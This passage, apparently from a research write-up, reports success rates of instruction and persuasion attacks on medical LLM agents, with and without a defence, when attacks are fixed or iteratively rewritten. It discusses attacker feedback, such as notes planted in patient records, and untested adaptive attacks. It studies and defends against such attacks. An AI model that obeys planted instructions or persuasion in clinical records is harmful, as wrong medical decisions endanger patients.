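| System and starting attack | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, with defence | Rewritten, no defence | Rewritten, with defence |
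|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, instruction | 79.5% | 9.1% | 84% | 35% |
| Single agent, persuasion | 38.4% | 6.3% | 54% | 29% |
| MDAgents, instruction | 57.6% | 9.1% | 77% | 31% |
| MDAgents, persuasion | 38.1% | 4.4% | 64% | 27% |

The defence still prevents many wrong decisions, but an attacker who keeps rewriting the attack succeeds about three to six times as often as one who doesn't. The relative reduction in wrong decisions falls from 84–89% to 46–60%. The absolute reduction falls less, from 32–70 percentage points to 25–49, because rewriting also helps the attacker when there is no defence. With only 100 questions, each success rate for rewritten attacks has a margin of error of up to about ten points.

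It isn't clear that the attacker learned anything from the answers. Five rewrites allow six attempts, and at the fixed rates, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed between 24% and 44% of the time. Sakib and colleagues found similar rates. A comparison with the same number of rewrites made without seeing any answers would show how much the feedback contributed.

Whether the gains last matters in practice because attackers get feedback less easily in a hospital than in a bank. Someone who plants a note in a patient's record will seldom see the resulting decision, but someone using a medical chatbot sees every reply and can try again at once. No one has yet tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can keep rewriting the attack. Sakib and colleagues expect that attacks optimised with access to the defence's own models could succeed more often.
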